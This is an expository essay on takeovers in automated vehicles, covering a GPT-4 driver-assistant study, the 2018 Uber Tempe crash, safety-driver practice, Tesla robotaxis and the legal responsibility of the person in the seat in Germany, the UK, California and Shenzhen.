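With a language model, a car can adapt its messages to the road and to what the person is doing. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Driver Assistant*, tested this at Zhejiang University with an assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. An eye tracker recorded what the driver was doing. The assistant compared this with the traffic, weather, light and road conditions to determine whether to give friendly advice about paying attention. After interviews with drivers, the researchers instructed the model to be brief and casual, to avoid commands and not to dwell on bad consequences.

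The researchers analysed data from 36 people who used both the assistant and a simpler system in a simulated Level 3 car. The simpler system gave fixed spoken warnings such as "Construction zone approaching". Participants could read on a phone, type on the car's screen, drink water or fetch something from the back seat. The table gives the average number of these tasks they did in five minutes on each kind of road.

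| Risk on the road | Fixed warnings | Language-model advice |
|---|---|---|
| None: clear weather, light traffic | 6.31 | 4.51 |
| Low: rain, slippery surface | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium: roadworks, single lane | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High: evening, heavy traffic | 1.66 | 3.11 |

The assistant reduced the total number of tasks, and participants rated it as more useful than the fixed warnings. With the fixed warnings, they did about a quarter as many tasks on the riskiest road as on the safest, compared with more than two-thirds as many with the assistant. On the riskiest road, they did nearly twice as many tasks with the assistant as with the fixed warnings. Calibrated reliance should be uneven, with people doing other things when the road is easy and stopping when it gets difficult, but Xiang and colleagues regard the more even pattern with the assistant as an advantage.

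The friendly tone may be part of the reason, since the model had instructions not to alarm anyone. A stricter prompt or a newer model might do better. The experiment measured tasks and eye movements, not takeovers, so it can't show whether the people who were still busy on the riskiest road would have taken the wheel more slowly.

### Whether explanations improve the takeover itself

Most of the favourable results come from people who did not have to take over. Participants in the experiments by Du et al., Omeiza et al., Kaufman et al. and Colley et al. only watched, and Avgousti's participants had buttons they didn't need to press. Among the studies with real takeover requests, those by Körber et al. and Wiehr et al. found benefits mainly in how people felt.

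There is some direct evidence that information helps people take over. Wiehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which early spoken and visual information about a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses and left more time before a collision. Omeiza and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Kunze and colleagues in which a display at the edge of people's vision showed how uncertain the car was, which reduced workload and improved takeovers. In both cases the information helped people prepare, by suggesting what to do or indicating that they might soon be needed. Neither study shows that telling people why the car needs them to take over also helps.

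The strongest argument for giving a reason for a takeover request is that people need to understand the traffic before they can drive well in it. But listening takes mental effort when they have the least to spare. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) suggests that both concerns are valid. The study used data from a driving simulator to predict how efficiently people responded, how safely they drove and how they experienced the takeover. Situation awareness and spare mental capacity made distinct contributions to the predictions. An explanation that improves awareness but uses up capacity could therefore help with one part of the takeover and harm another, and a single measure such as reaction time might miss this trade-off.

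Delay is a less serious objection, because people can start taking over while a message plays. The message slows them down if they wait for it to end or if it distracts them from the road, as it did some of Wiehr's participants. A few words about where the hazard is should cause little waiting or distraction, and they direct people's eyes to something they have to look at anyway.

Over-trust is harder to rule out, because it would develop over months of ordinary use and these experiments lasted about an hour or less. Kaufman and colleagues cite two studies of other kinds of AI, one in which explanations reduced over-reliance and one in which they increased it. The risk is probably greatest for explanations during uneventful driving, when repeated correct and reassuring messages give people less and less reason to look up. A message about a limit, such as roadworks the car can't handle, is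 more likely to make people careful.

This evidence gives carmakers good reason to warn people early, tell them where the hazard is, and save the full explanation until after the takeover. To find out whether the explanation itself helps, researchers would need to compare how people drive after messages of the same length with and without one. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a suitable set-up. Participants do something else, such as reading a book, until the simulated car approaches roadworks and prompts them to take over, which they do by pressing the brake. The researchers vary the task, the warning time and the format of the request, starting from a buzzer and the text "Please take over". Researchers could also include a few requests that give the wrong lane for the hazard, to test whether people check the road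 before they steer.

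## Level 4 vehicles: optional takeovers and safety drivers

At Level 4, a late takeover should delay the occupant but not endanger them. The owner of a car with a Level 4 motorway system can still take the wheel if they want to, although SAE classes them as a passenger until they do. A safety driver in a test vehicle must take the wheel whenever the unfinished system makes a dangerous mistake. The owner's likely error is taking over unnecessarily, while the safety driver's is failing to take over when necessary.

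### Offering, delaying and refusing control

A Level 4 car has the most reason to offer control near the edge of its operating domain. A few minutes before the city exit, the commuter's car could announce the exit, ask whether the commuter wants to drive, and release the steering only after checking that they are awake and watching the road. If they fail the check or don't answer, the car keeps driving and stops somewhere safe. A Level 3 car can't always keep control until the driver is better prepared.

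The commuter may also take the wheel without an offer from the system. SAE allows a Level 4 system to delay the handover, for example until the car has left a tight convoy. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the EU has since amended, set a much stricter rule for "dual mode" vehicles, which have a driver's seat and can be driven by either a person or the system. They could switch between the two only at a standstill.

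This rule makes most research on takeover times irrelevant, because a person who takes over a parked vehicle can adjust the seat, check the mirrors and wake up properly before moving off. The rule suits the vehicles the text covers, which work in a fixed area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. It would suit commuters badly, because the car would have to stop beside the motorway to change drivers.

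If nobody takes over, a Level 4 vehicle carries out the fallback itself. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 vehicle with a fault turns on its hazard lights, moves to the hard shoulder, parks and calls for help. It may slow down and briefly leave its operating domain. But after a rare, catastrophic failure, such as losing the backup power when the main supply has already failed, the vehicle may only be able to stop where it is, which could leave an occupant in a live lane.

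### When a voluntary takeover adds risk

Taking over makes the trip safer only if the person has information the system lacks or would drive the next stretch better. A smell of smoke is a good reason to intervene, but people also intervene, or want to, for weaker reasons. The Dutch driving assessors often took over just because the car was holding up traffic. In the Oxford experiment, faulty explanations made people want to drive even though the car was driving correctly.

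The occupant's condition matters more at Level 4 because occupants are allowed to sleep, and people drive badly just after waking. The worst case is probably that hard braking wakes the occupant, who grabs the wheel in alarm, since the car is likely to be dealing with a hazard at that moment. Level 4 cars may also appeal to people who have been drinking.

A Level 4 car may not be able to tell whether an occupant who wants to take over is ready to drive. The European Commission's 2022 text exempts fully automated vehicles from the rules on monitoring whether a driver is available. The exemption is reasonable for an occupant with no driving duties, but it means a manufacturer could leave out the camera that would check someone who suddenly wants to drive. That check is more important in a car that can hand over control while moving than in one that does so only when parked.

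Refusing the occupant control altogether also has a drawback, because they may have noticed a real fault. A stop control deals with most such cases, since it lets a worried person act without driving. SAE International describes an emergency lever for vehicles without driving controls, which makes the system pull over or, if it can't, stop in its path.

Some vehicles carry an employee who can give the driving system certain commands but can't drive. The European Commission calls this person an "on-board operator". They may switch the system on or off, order it to stop, change the route, or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After an automatic stop, they may tell the vehicle to move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. The system does all the driving, so an on-board operator is not an auxiliary driver, although passengers may assume that a uniformed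 person at the front could take over.

### Supervising without a prompt

A safety driver has working controls and a duty to use them. The job is similar to a Level 3 user's but much harder.

| | Owner of a Level 4 car | Level 3 user | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| May look away from the road | Yes | Yes | No |
| May sleep | Yes | No | No |
| Who has to notice that the system can't cope | The system | Mainly the system | The safety driver |
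| If the person does nothing | The car stops itself | Under UN Regulation 157, the car stops itself | The vehicle may carry on into a crash |

A safety driver has to notice mistakes that the system hasn't detected, so unlike a Level 3 user, they can't wait for a signal to take over. The whole job is the kind of watching that Bainbridge thought people couldn't keep up for more than half an hour. It gets harder as the system improves, because mistakes become rarer.

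### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system and Vasquez did.

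| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 71 km/h | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead. The system classifies her as a vehicle that is not in its path. |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object. The system treats it as stationary. |
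| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other". The predicted path alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | The system classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The system classifies her as an unknown object, partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | The system classifies her as a bicycle in its path. It is too late to steer around her, and a one-second delay begins. |
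| About 1 | | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The delay ends. The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel. |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but the software never identified her as crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine which way she was moving. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

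Uber added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the system held off braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act, but it did not notify the operator of the delay. After that second, it would brake if braking at up to 7 m/s² could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently rather than brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

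Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensor performance. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the others. Because both automatic safeguards were weakened, preventing a crash depended mainly on the operator.

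### What the operator was doing

Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and had covered the route 73 times with the automation on. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired or impaired. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Records from the streaming company show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

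Earlier on the same trip, the system had warned her that it was switching itself off, and she took manual control three seconds later, which is close to the average takeover time in simulator studies. She responded normally to that warning but later failed to notice a problem without one.

An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. Police could see an officer dressed like Herzberg from 194 metres away under the same lighting, although they were driving at walking pace and knew where to look. In the crash, the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, as Herzberg was entering the lane beside it. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

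Even 1.9 seconds is not long for someone supervising a machine. A person driving an ordinary car brakes on seeing a pedestrian, but a safety driver has to wonder whether the software has detected her too. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the system misclassified something. Waiting to see whether the car would slow down would have used up much of the available time. Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which shortens the time needed to move but not the time needed to decide whether to intervene.

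### The board's findings and the court case

The NTSB does not assign legal blame. It named as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate defence against complacency. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.
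- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, and the drugs in her blood may have impaired her judgement.
- Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee automated vehicle tests.

The board called the distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people watch a system less carefully because it rarely fails. It concluded from earlier research that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Complacency doesn't fully explain the distraction, because Vasquez chose to stream a programme, but Uber had made that choice easy. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same road, and nothing in the car reacted.

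The car had a camera facing her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Uber knew that some operators broke the phone rule, because these checks caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut its crews from two people to one. A new tablet had made it simpler to log events, and smaller crews let the company run more cars. General Motors' Cruise still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A colleague in the next seat would have seen the phone within minutes. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a safeguard and gave the remaining one more to do.

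Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's messaging app on a work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the tablet, which recorded no input from her at the time. These accounts differ on which screen she was looking at, but in all of them she was looking away from the road.

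Uber restored two-person crews when it resumed testing in December 2018. It added a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited its tests to 40 km/h. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The technical repairs may therefore have mattered more than the extra person, but they corrected a known mistake, and a safety driver is there to catch undiscovered ones.

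### Selection, training and shifts

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published the most detailed industry guidance, *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), in the month the board adopted its report. The guidance is voluntary and covers people who supervise Level 4 and Level 5 prototypes on public roads. SAE International (2020) then substantially updated J3018, its own guidance on road tests, to include the consortium's material. J3018 also covers Level 3 prototypes but not remote driving.

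The consortium recommends choosing people with at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic offences in the past three years. They should pass a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal record check. Interviewers should also look for candidates who are interested in new technology but don't trust it naively, and who expect the system to fail.

Training moves from the classroom to a closed course and then to public roads:

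1. Trainees first drive manually, practising emergency manoeuvres and defensive driving. They must pass a written exam and a driving test.
2. They learn what each sensor does badly as well as what it does well, so that they know when to be suspicious.
3. On the closed course, instructors introduce faults that the automation can't handle, and the trainee has to take over. The consortium says that nobody should do this on a public road.
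4. Trainees then supervise the system in traffic beside an experienced colleague.

Uber's operators had received similar training, including encounters with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Training teaches operators how to respond to a hazard they have seen, but it can't keep them watching the road for two hours. The rest of the guidance covers how to keep them attentive.

The consortium recommends at least two people on board during early testing, so that one can watch the road while the other handles the equipment and takes notes. The safety driver may not use a personal phone, eat, smoke or wear headphones, and the crew should talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle. A camera should warn inattentive drivers immediately, or the company should review recordings periodically. According to the guidance, this monitoring may become more important as the technology matures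 and drivers' attention is more likely to wander. Managers should brief the crew on software changes before each trip or at least daily, because an update can make the car behave in unfamiliar ways.

| | Longest time driving or supervising | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Uber before the crash | 10 hours | 20 to 40 minutes after at most 4.5 hours |
| Uber after the crash | 4 hours a shift in the driver's seat | After 2 hours |
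| Consortium's guidance | Each company sets its own limit | 15 minutes every 2 hours, adjusted to conditions |

The two-hour figure has little research behind it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium acknowledges that there are no definitive studies of shift limits for safety drivers, and points to American limits for other jobs, such as 11 hours at the wheel for lorry drivers carrying cargo. These are poor comparisons, because steering keeps a lorry driver occupied. Two hours is four times Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching, and far longer than it took idle people in the Braunschweig simulator to show signs of fatigue. Safety drivers are trained and can talk to a colleague, so they may stay alert for longer, but swapping seats every half-hour would fit the evidence better.

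### What disengagement counts measure

Companies have often cited disengagements as a sign of how well a system drives. The Californian testing rules that the consortium quotes define a disengagement as the automation switching off because it has detected a failure, or the test driver having to take over immediately for safety. The average distance driven per disengagement therefore seems to measure reliability.

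The number of disengagements depends heavily on the safety driver, because a cautious driver takes over early and often, and a bold or inattentive one rarely does. A low count can therefore make a poorly supervised trip look good. Vasquez spent a third of her trip looking at the console, but until the last fraction of a second, the log contained only one takeover, about 19 minutes earlier, in which she responded promptly.

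Companies also choose where to test, and one that drives mainly on wide, quiet suburban roads will report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a busy city centre, even if its system is worse. A near miss with a cyclist also counts the same as a takeover that turns out to have been unnecessary. To tell them apart, engineers would have to simulate what the car would have done if the person had not taken over.

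The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids the word "disengagement" because many people use it whenever the automation turns off, including at the end of a test or when the driver needs a rest. Disengagements can still help a company find faults in its own software when it knows the route, the driver and the reason. But they are a poor basis for comparing companies or judging how a vehicle would drive with nobody there to correct it.

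### Tesla's robotaxis without a monitor

By late 2026 Tesla was running some robotaxis with no employee on board to supervise. In July the company claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with no notable incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). In August, Bonk wrote that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously (2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla announced on 3 September that it had passed one million miles without in-vehicle safety monitors (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

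These distances are too short to show much about serious crashes. If there were no "notable" incidents (Tesla's word) in 380,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as one every 127,000 miles, at 95 percent confidence. By comparison, Uber's test cars had travelled the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, or about 560,000 miles if those were full laps.

People can still intervene remotely after the monitor is taken out of the car. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found in federal crash reports that robotaxi crashes had grown faster than mileage. It also counted five interventions by remote operators and argued that these cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4. Whether they do depends on what the operators did. SAE allows a remote assistant to advise a Level 4 vehicle, but a system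 that can't reach a safe stop without a remote person driving it would not meet the definition.

Waymo, Tesla's main rival in robotaxis, disputes that a company can reach driverless operation by gradually improving a driver-assistance system. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo called this approach a "false summit", without naming Tesla. Waymo has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Tempe evidence supports part of the argument. While a person supervises, the safety record reflects both the person and the machine, so it can't show how much the machine contributed.

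Tesla's next vehicle, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel, so no one on board can take over driving. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Tesla says the car may reach customers by the end of 2026, but argues that buyers won't be able to use it at all. If they eventually can, they will only ever be passengers, and the car will have to wait for someone outside it to deal with whatever the system can't handle.

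## Who is legally responsible before, during and after a takeover

In a takeover, driving passes from the car to a person within seconds. Legal responsibility may pass at a different moment, or stay with the person throughout, depending on the country and the kind of responsibility.

Criminal responsibility concerns punishment, for example when careless driving kills somebody. Civil liability determines who owes the victim compensation, and insurance determines who pays it. After a crash, the car's insurer may have to pay the victim in full even if the commuter in the car committed no offence. An insurer can't take over a conviction, so the person in the seat has most to fear from criminal law.

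### The rules in December 2026

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has included rules for Level 3 since 2017. An amendment in May 2026 changed its term for these systems from "highly or fully automated" to "automated" but left the user's duties unchanged.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would go further by protecting the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives, but this protection is not yet in force. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reported on 28 July 2026, in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, that the rules on permits for automated passenger services had taken effect in May, but much of the wider scheme still needed secondary legislation. The government wants self-driving vehicles on British roads by 2027, according to Highways News' *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

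California approved Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system in 2023. Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the system on.

Some of China's most detailed rules on legal responsibility are local, such as Shenzhen's regulations on intelligent and connected vehicles, which took effect in August 2022. The national standard GB 44721 sets technical requirements for the car from July 2027 but does not specify who is legally responsible for a crash.

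| Place | Main rules on the person in the seat | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Road Traffic Act, sections 1a and 1b | In force |
| UK | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, sections 46 to 52 | Awaiting commencement, so ordinary driving law applies |
| California | Vehicle Code, section 38750 | In force |
| Shenzhen | Regulations of 2022 | In force |

### While the car drives itself

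In Germany, the person may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must remain receptive enough to take over at any time. This role is close to SAE's fallback-ready user, but German law, unlike SAE, still calls the person the driver even when they are using the system properly and not steering. The drink-driving limit therefore applies to someone reading a book while a Level 3 system drives.

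German law lets this driver look away, so a prosecutor could hardly call them negligent for doing so. But the law gives them no general immunity. They must take over, even without a request, if they notice that the conditions for using the system no longer exist, or if obvious circumstances should make them notice.

A burst tyre is obvious to anyone on board, but thickening fog may not be obvious to someone absorbed in a film. If courts judge what is obvious from the position of an attentive driver, they will partly withdraw the permission to look away. The duty to take over makes more sense if courts ask what a person using the system as intended would have noticed.

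The British Act calls the person the "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature designed for such a user is engaged. The definition does not depend on an SAE level, so it could also cover someone in the driver's seat of a Level 4 motorway car. The user-in-charge is not guilty of offences that arise from the way the vehicle is driven, such as running a red light.

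For other purposes, the user-in-charge still counts as the driver. The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so it would not protect someone who was drunk or had no licence. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or a parking offence if the user chose to leave the car where it had stopped. Users lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the vehicle to make the system work outside its authorised conditions. A user who moves to the back seat keeps their duties until someone else takes their place or takes control, or the system switches off.

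Responsibility for how the car drives goes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. Shoosmiths, another law firm, says this entity is also responsible for meeting other regulatory requirements. The immunity covers only authorised vehicles, so the owner of a "Level 2++" car would get none. From 7 January 2027, companies will be barred from marketing such cars to British users as "self-driving" or "autonomous", which may prevent some owners from assuming they are protected.

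California gives its operator no comparable immunity, so a court would have to decide whether someone who relied on an approved system had been careless. Shenzhen's regulations are stricter. If a Level 3 or Level 4 car has a driver, that person must stay in the driver's seat, watch the car and its surroundings, and be ready to take over. Level 3 technology is supposed to make such constant monitoring unnecessary.

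Germany has a separate scheme for Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas. It replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor", who can approve manoeuvres or deactivate the system from outside the vehicle. Occupants can also deactivate the system without taking on a driver's duties, and the vehicle must then bring itself to a safe stop.

### Between the request and the takeover

Once the car issues a takeover request, German law requires the driver to resume control *unverzüglich*, usually translated as "without delay". According to a paper published by the German parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag, this means "without culpable hesitation", which depends on the individual case. A driver who takes a moment to put down a tablet and check the mirrors should not be culpable, but a driver who finishes reading a chapter first would be.

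The law does not say how many seconds a driver has to take over, and it requires only that the car give its warning with "sufficient" time in reserve. While the law was still a bill, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that it defined neither a timely request nor the intended use of the system. A flexible standard can allow for heavy traffic or a slow older driver, but it also means that drivers learn only after a crash whether they were quick enough.

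UN Regulation 157 normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it starts an automatic stop. This rule applies to the car and does not give the driver ten seconds of legal protection. A German court could find that a driver who saw the request immediately and did nothing for eight seconds was at fault for hesitating.

The British Act sets a clearer boundary, because the immunity lasts until the end of a "transition period" that starts with a "transition demand". Each system's authorisation sets the length of that period. If it is ten seconds, a commuter who has not taken over after six seconds is still protected, whatever they were doing.

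After the period ends, the immunity normally stops, even if the car is still steering itself. A prosecutor would still have to show that the person's conduct amounted to an offence, because under section 49 being treated as the driver does not make everything the vehicle does the person's own act. The immunity continues, however, if the offence results from the vehicle failing to deal safely with an unanswered demand, which its authorisation requires it to do.

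A person relying on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, which an ordinary owner could rarely do without data from the car. If they instead blame the vehicle's response after the transition period, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

### Once the person is driving

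After the takeover, ordinary driving law applies in all four places. A person who drives away from the roadworks and carelessly hits somebody ten minutes later can't blame the automation.

The first few seconds after a takeover are harder to judge because the car may hand over in a dangerous situation, such as when it is so close to the vehicle ahead that a collision is almost unavoidable. The British immunity can therefore continue after the person takes control if the offence results from something the vehicle did earlier. But it does not apply if the offence also results from the person driving worse than a careful and competent driver could reasonably be expected to drive "in the circumstances".

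German law has no equivalent rule for the handover, so a court would apply the general law of negligence. The court could make allowance for the emergency, but the driver can't know beforehand how much.

### Compensation, insurance and Mercedes-Benz's promise

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains that in Germany a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for damage from its operation even when not at fault. A technical failure normally gives the keeper no defence. The victim can claim directly from the vehicle's compulsory insurer whether the system or the person was driving, and does not have to wait for that to be established.

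The driver is also liable, but only if at fault. The law presumes fault, so the driver has to prove that they took proper care. For crashes caused by the use of automated driving, the Road Traffic Act doubles the limits on liability, from €5 million to €10 million for deaths and injuries and from €1 million to €2 million for property damage. These limits apply to claims under the Act, not to every claim against a manufacturer.

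The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. The parliament's research service considers the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers the biggest remaining challenge for wider use. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should make claims against manufacturers easier for injured people. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume the product was defective.

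The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is already in force (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026). Under the Act, if an insured vehicle on the government's list causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim from whoever was responsible. California requires the manufacturer to show that it can cover damages of $5 million.

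The auxiliary driver may also be the person injured. The British 2018 Act generally covers the insured person's own injuries, unless the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself at an unsuitable time. Under German law, anyone engaged in operating the vehicle cannot claim under the keeper's strict liability. Because a Level 3 user remains the driver, they would probably have to claim from the manufacturer or their own accident insurance, even if they had used the system correctly.

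Mercedes-Benz has a narrower account of its liability than its reputation suggests. For Germany, it has pointed to the existing division of liability between keeper, driver and manufacturer, under which the company answers for defects in its product. This explanation does not promise that the company will pay for every crash with Drive Pilot on. Its reputation is for having accepted liability more broadly, and in 2022 the American magazine Road & Track reported that it would take legal responsibility while the system was on.

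Even with a broader promise, a carmaker could only agree to reimburse the customer. It couldn't stop a prosecutor from charging the customer or remove the customer's duty to respond to a takeover request.

### What the recorder shows

Regulation 157 requires a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. It stores specific events rather than the whole trip, including the system switching on or off, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, the start of an automatic stop, severe failures and detected collisions. It also stores the cause of each switch-off, such as the person steering or pressing the off button, and the reason for each takeover request, such as an unplanned event or a driver who seemed unavailable.

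Investigators can use these entries to establish who was in control at impact. Suppose the commuter's car issues a request at 08:14:00, the commuter switches the system off by steering at 08:14:04, and the car detects a collision at 08:14:06. The system was driving for the first four seconds and the commuter for the last two.

The regulation requires the times to be accurate only to within one second, so a response logged as four seconds may have taken three or five. That difference matters when the whole sequence lasts six seconds. The recorder preserves the order of events, so the investigators would still know that the takeover came before the collision.

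The log does not show whether the commuter could respond. It is not required to record where they were looking, what they were holding or whether they had understood the traffic. The switch-off entry is a little evidence that they could respond, because the system should have checked that they were attentive before switching off, but a person can pass that check just by looking at the road.

The absence of availability warnings is similarly weak evidence that the person was ready, because it means only that the car had classified them as available. A manufacturer might present this classification as proof of readiness, although the regulation never required the car to measure readiness.

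Germany's own rules for Level 3 also require the car to record its position and the time whenever control changes or the system issues a takeover request. In *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019), ADAC, the German motoring club, pointed out that nobody had yet settled where to keep this data or how those entitled to it would get access. A driver accused of reacting too slowly needs that access as much as the manufacturer does.

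German Level 4 vehicles have to store much more, including speed, acceleration, weather conditions and commands from outside. The fuller record is therefore required for vehicles that have no driver to blame. California requires at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, which would cover a six-second handover. But the rule refers to collisions in autonomous mode, so a manufacturer could argue that it does not apply if the person took over two seconds before the crash.

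### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who absorbs the blame instead protects the technology and the company behind it.

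She starts from the premise that automation spreads control among several people. Designers decide what the machine can do, managers decide how people use it, and the operator steps in when it fails. But investigators, courts and journalists are used to looking for one person who made a mistake. The operator is easy to find because they were present and their last action is visible, while the design decisions may be years old.

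One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators misunderstood the state of the reactor partly because a control-room light indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, although it was stuck open. Another is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly an aircraft whose situation they did not understand. In both cases people made serious errors, but the automation had also made errors likely.

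A Level 3 car encourages the person behind the wheel to stop watching the road, then returns control when it can't handle a situation. German law treats that person as the driver throughout. German criminal law also applies only to individuals, so a carmaker can't be convicted of causing a death, although its employees can. Identifying an engineer whose negligence caused a particular crash is much harder than identifying the person behind the wheel.

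Elish's argument is about how people distribute blame, so it does not show that a particular operator was innocent. Operators sometimes have enough control to deserve blame, as the safety driver in the Tempe crash did when she stopped watching the road. Even in that case, the prosecution of one operator covered a much narrower set of causes than the NTSB's report.

A clear immunity can answer much of her concern. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended one for Britain in 2022. It stops prosecutors from treating a person as responsible for the car's driving just because they were behind the wheel. A reliable record of the handover supports the immunity by showing when the car was driving. The two work best together when control changes at a clear moment and the person has time beforehand to understand what is happening on the road.

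### A crash six seconds after a request

Suppose the commuter is reading on a tablet at 90 km/h when the car detects a roadworks trailer blocking the lane and issues a takeover request. Six seconds and up to 150 metres later, a crash kills someone. In one version, the commuter has not taken over and the car hits the trailer. In the other, the commuter takes the wheel after four seconds, swerves without checking the mirror and hits a car in the next lane.

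| Criminal position of the commuter | Car still driving | Commuter driving |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Depends on whether they hesitated culpably | Depends on whether the swerve was negligent |
| UK, once the 2024 Act applies | Immune if the transition period is still running | Immune only if the car's earlier driving caused the offence and the commuter's own driving was good enough |
| California | No special immunity | No special immunity |
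| Shenzhen | Treated as the driver, with a duty to have been watching | Treated as the driver |

If the car is still driving, most of the evidence suggests that the system is responsible. Regulation 157 requires it to be able to stop for a blocked lane without the person's help. Six seconds is also a normal delay for a distracted person, judging by the Tetris players in Kuehn and colleagues' experiment. A German prosecutor would struggle to show culpable hesitation, but the commuter might still face an investigation. In Britain, the immunity would probably protect the commuter once the recorder showed when the car made the request.

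In Germany, the victim's family could claim from the insurer of the commuter's car in either version, and so could the owner of the trailer or car that it hit. The insurer would have a much stronger claim against the manufacturer if the system was driving.

If the commuter is driving, the recorder's data counts against them. It shows a request, a successful takeover and two seconds of human driving before the collision. An investigator with only these entries could easily conclude that the car had worked properly and the commuter had made a mistake. The entries would not show that the commuter had been reading four seconds earlier or had seen the trailer before they saw the car beside them.

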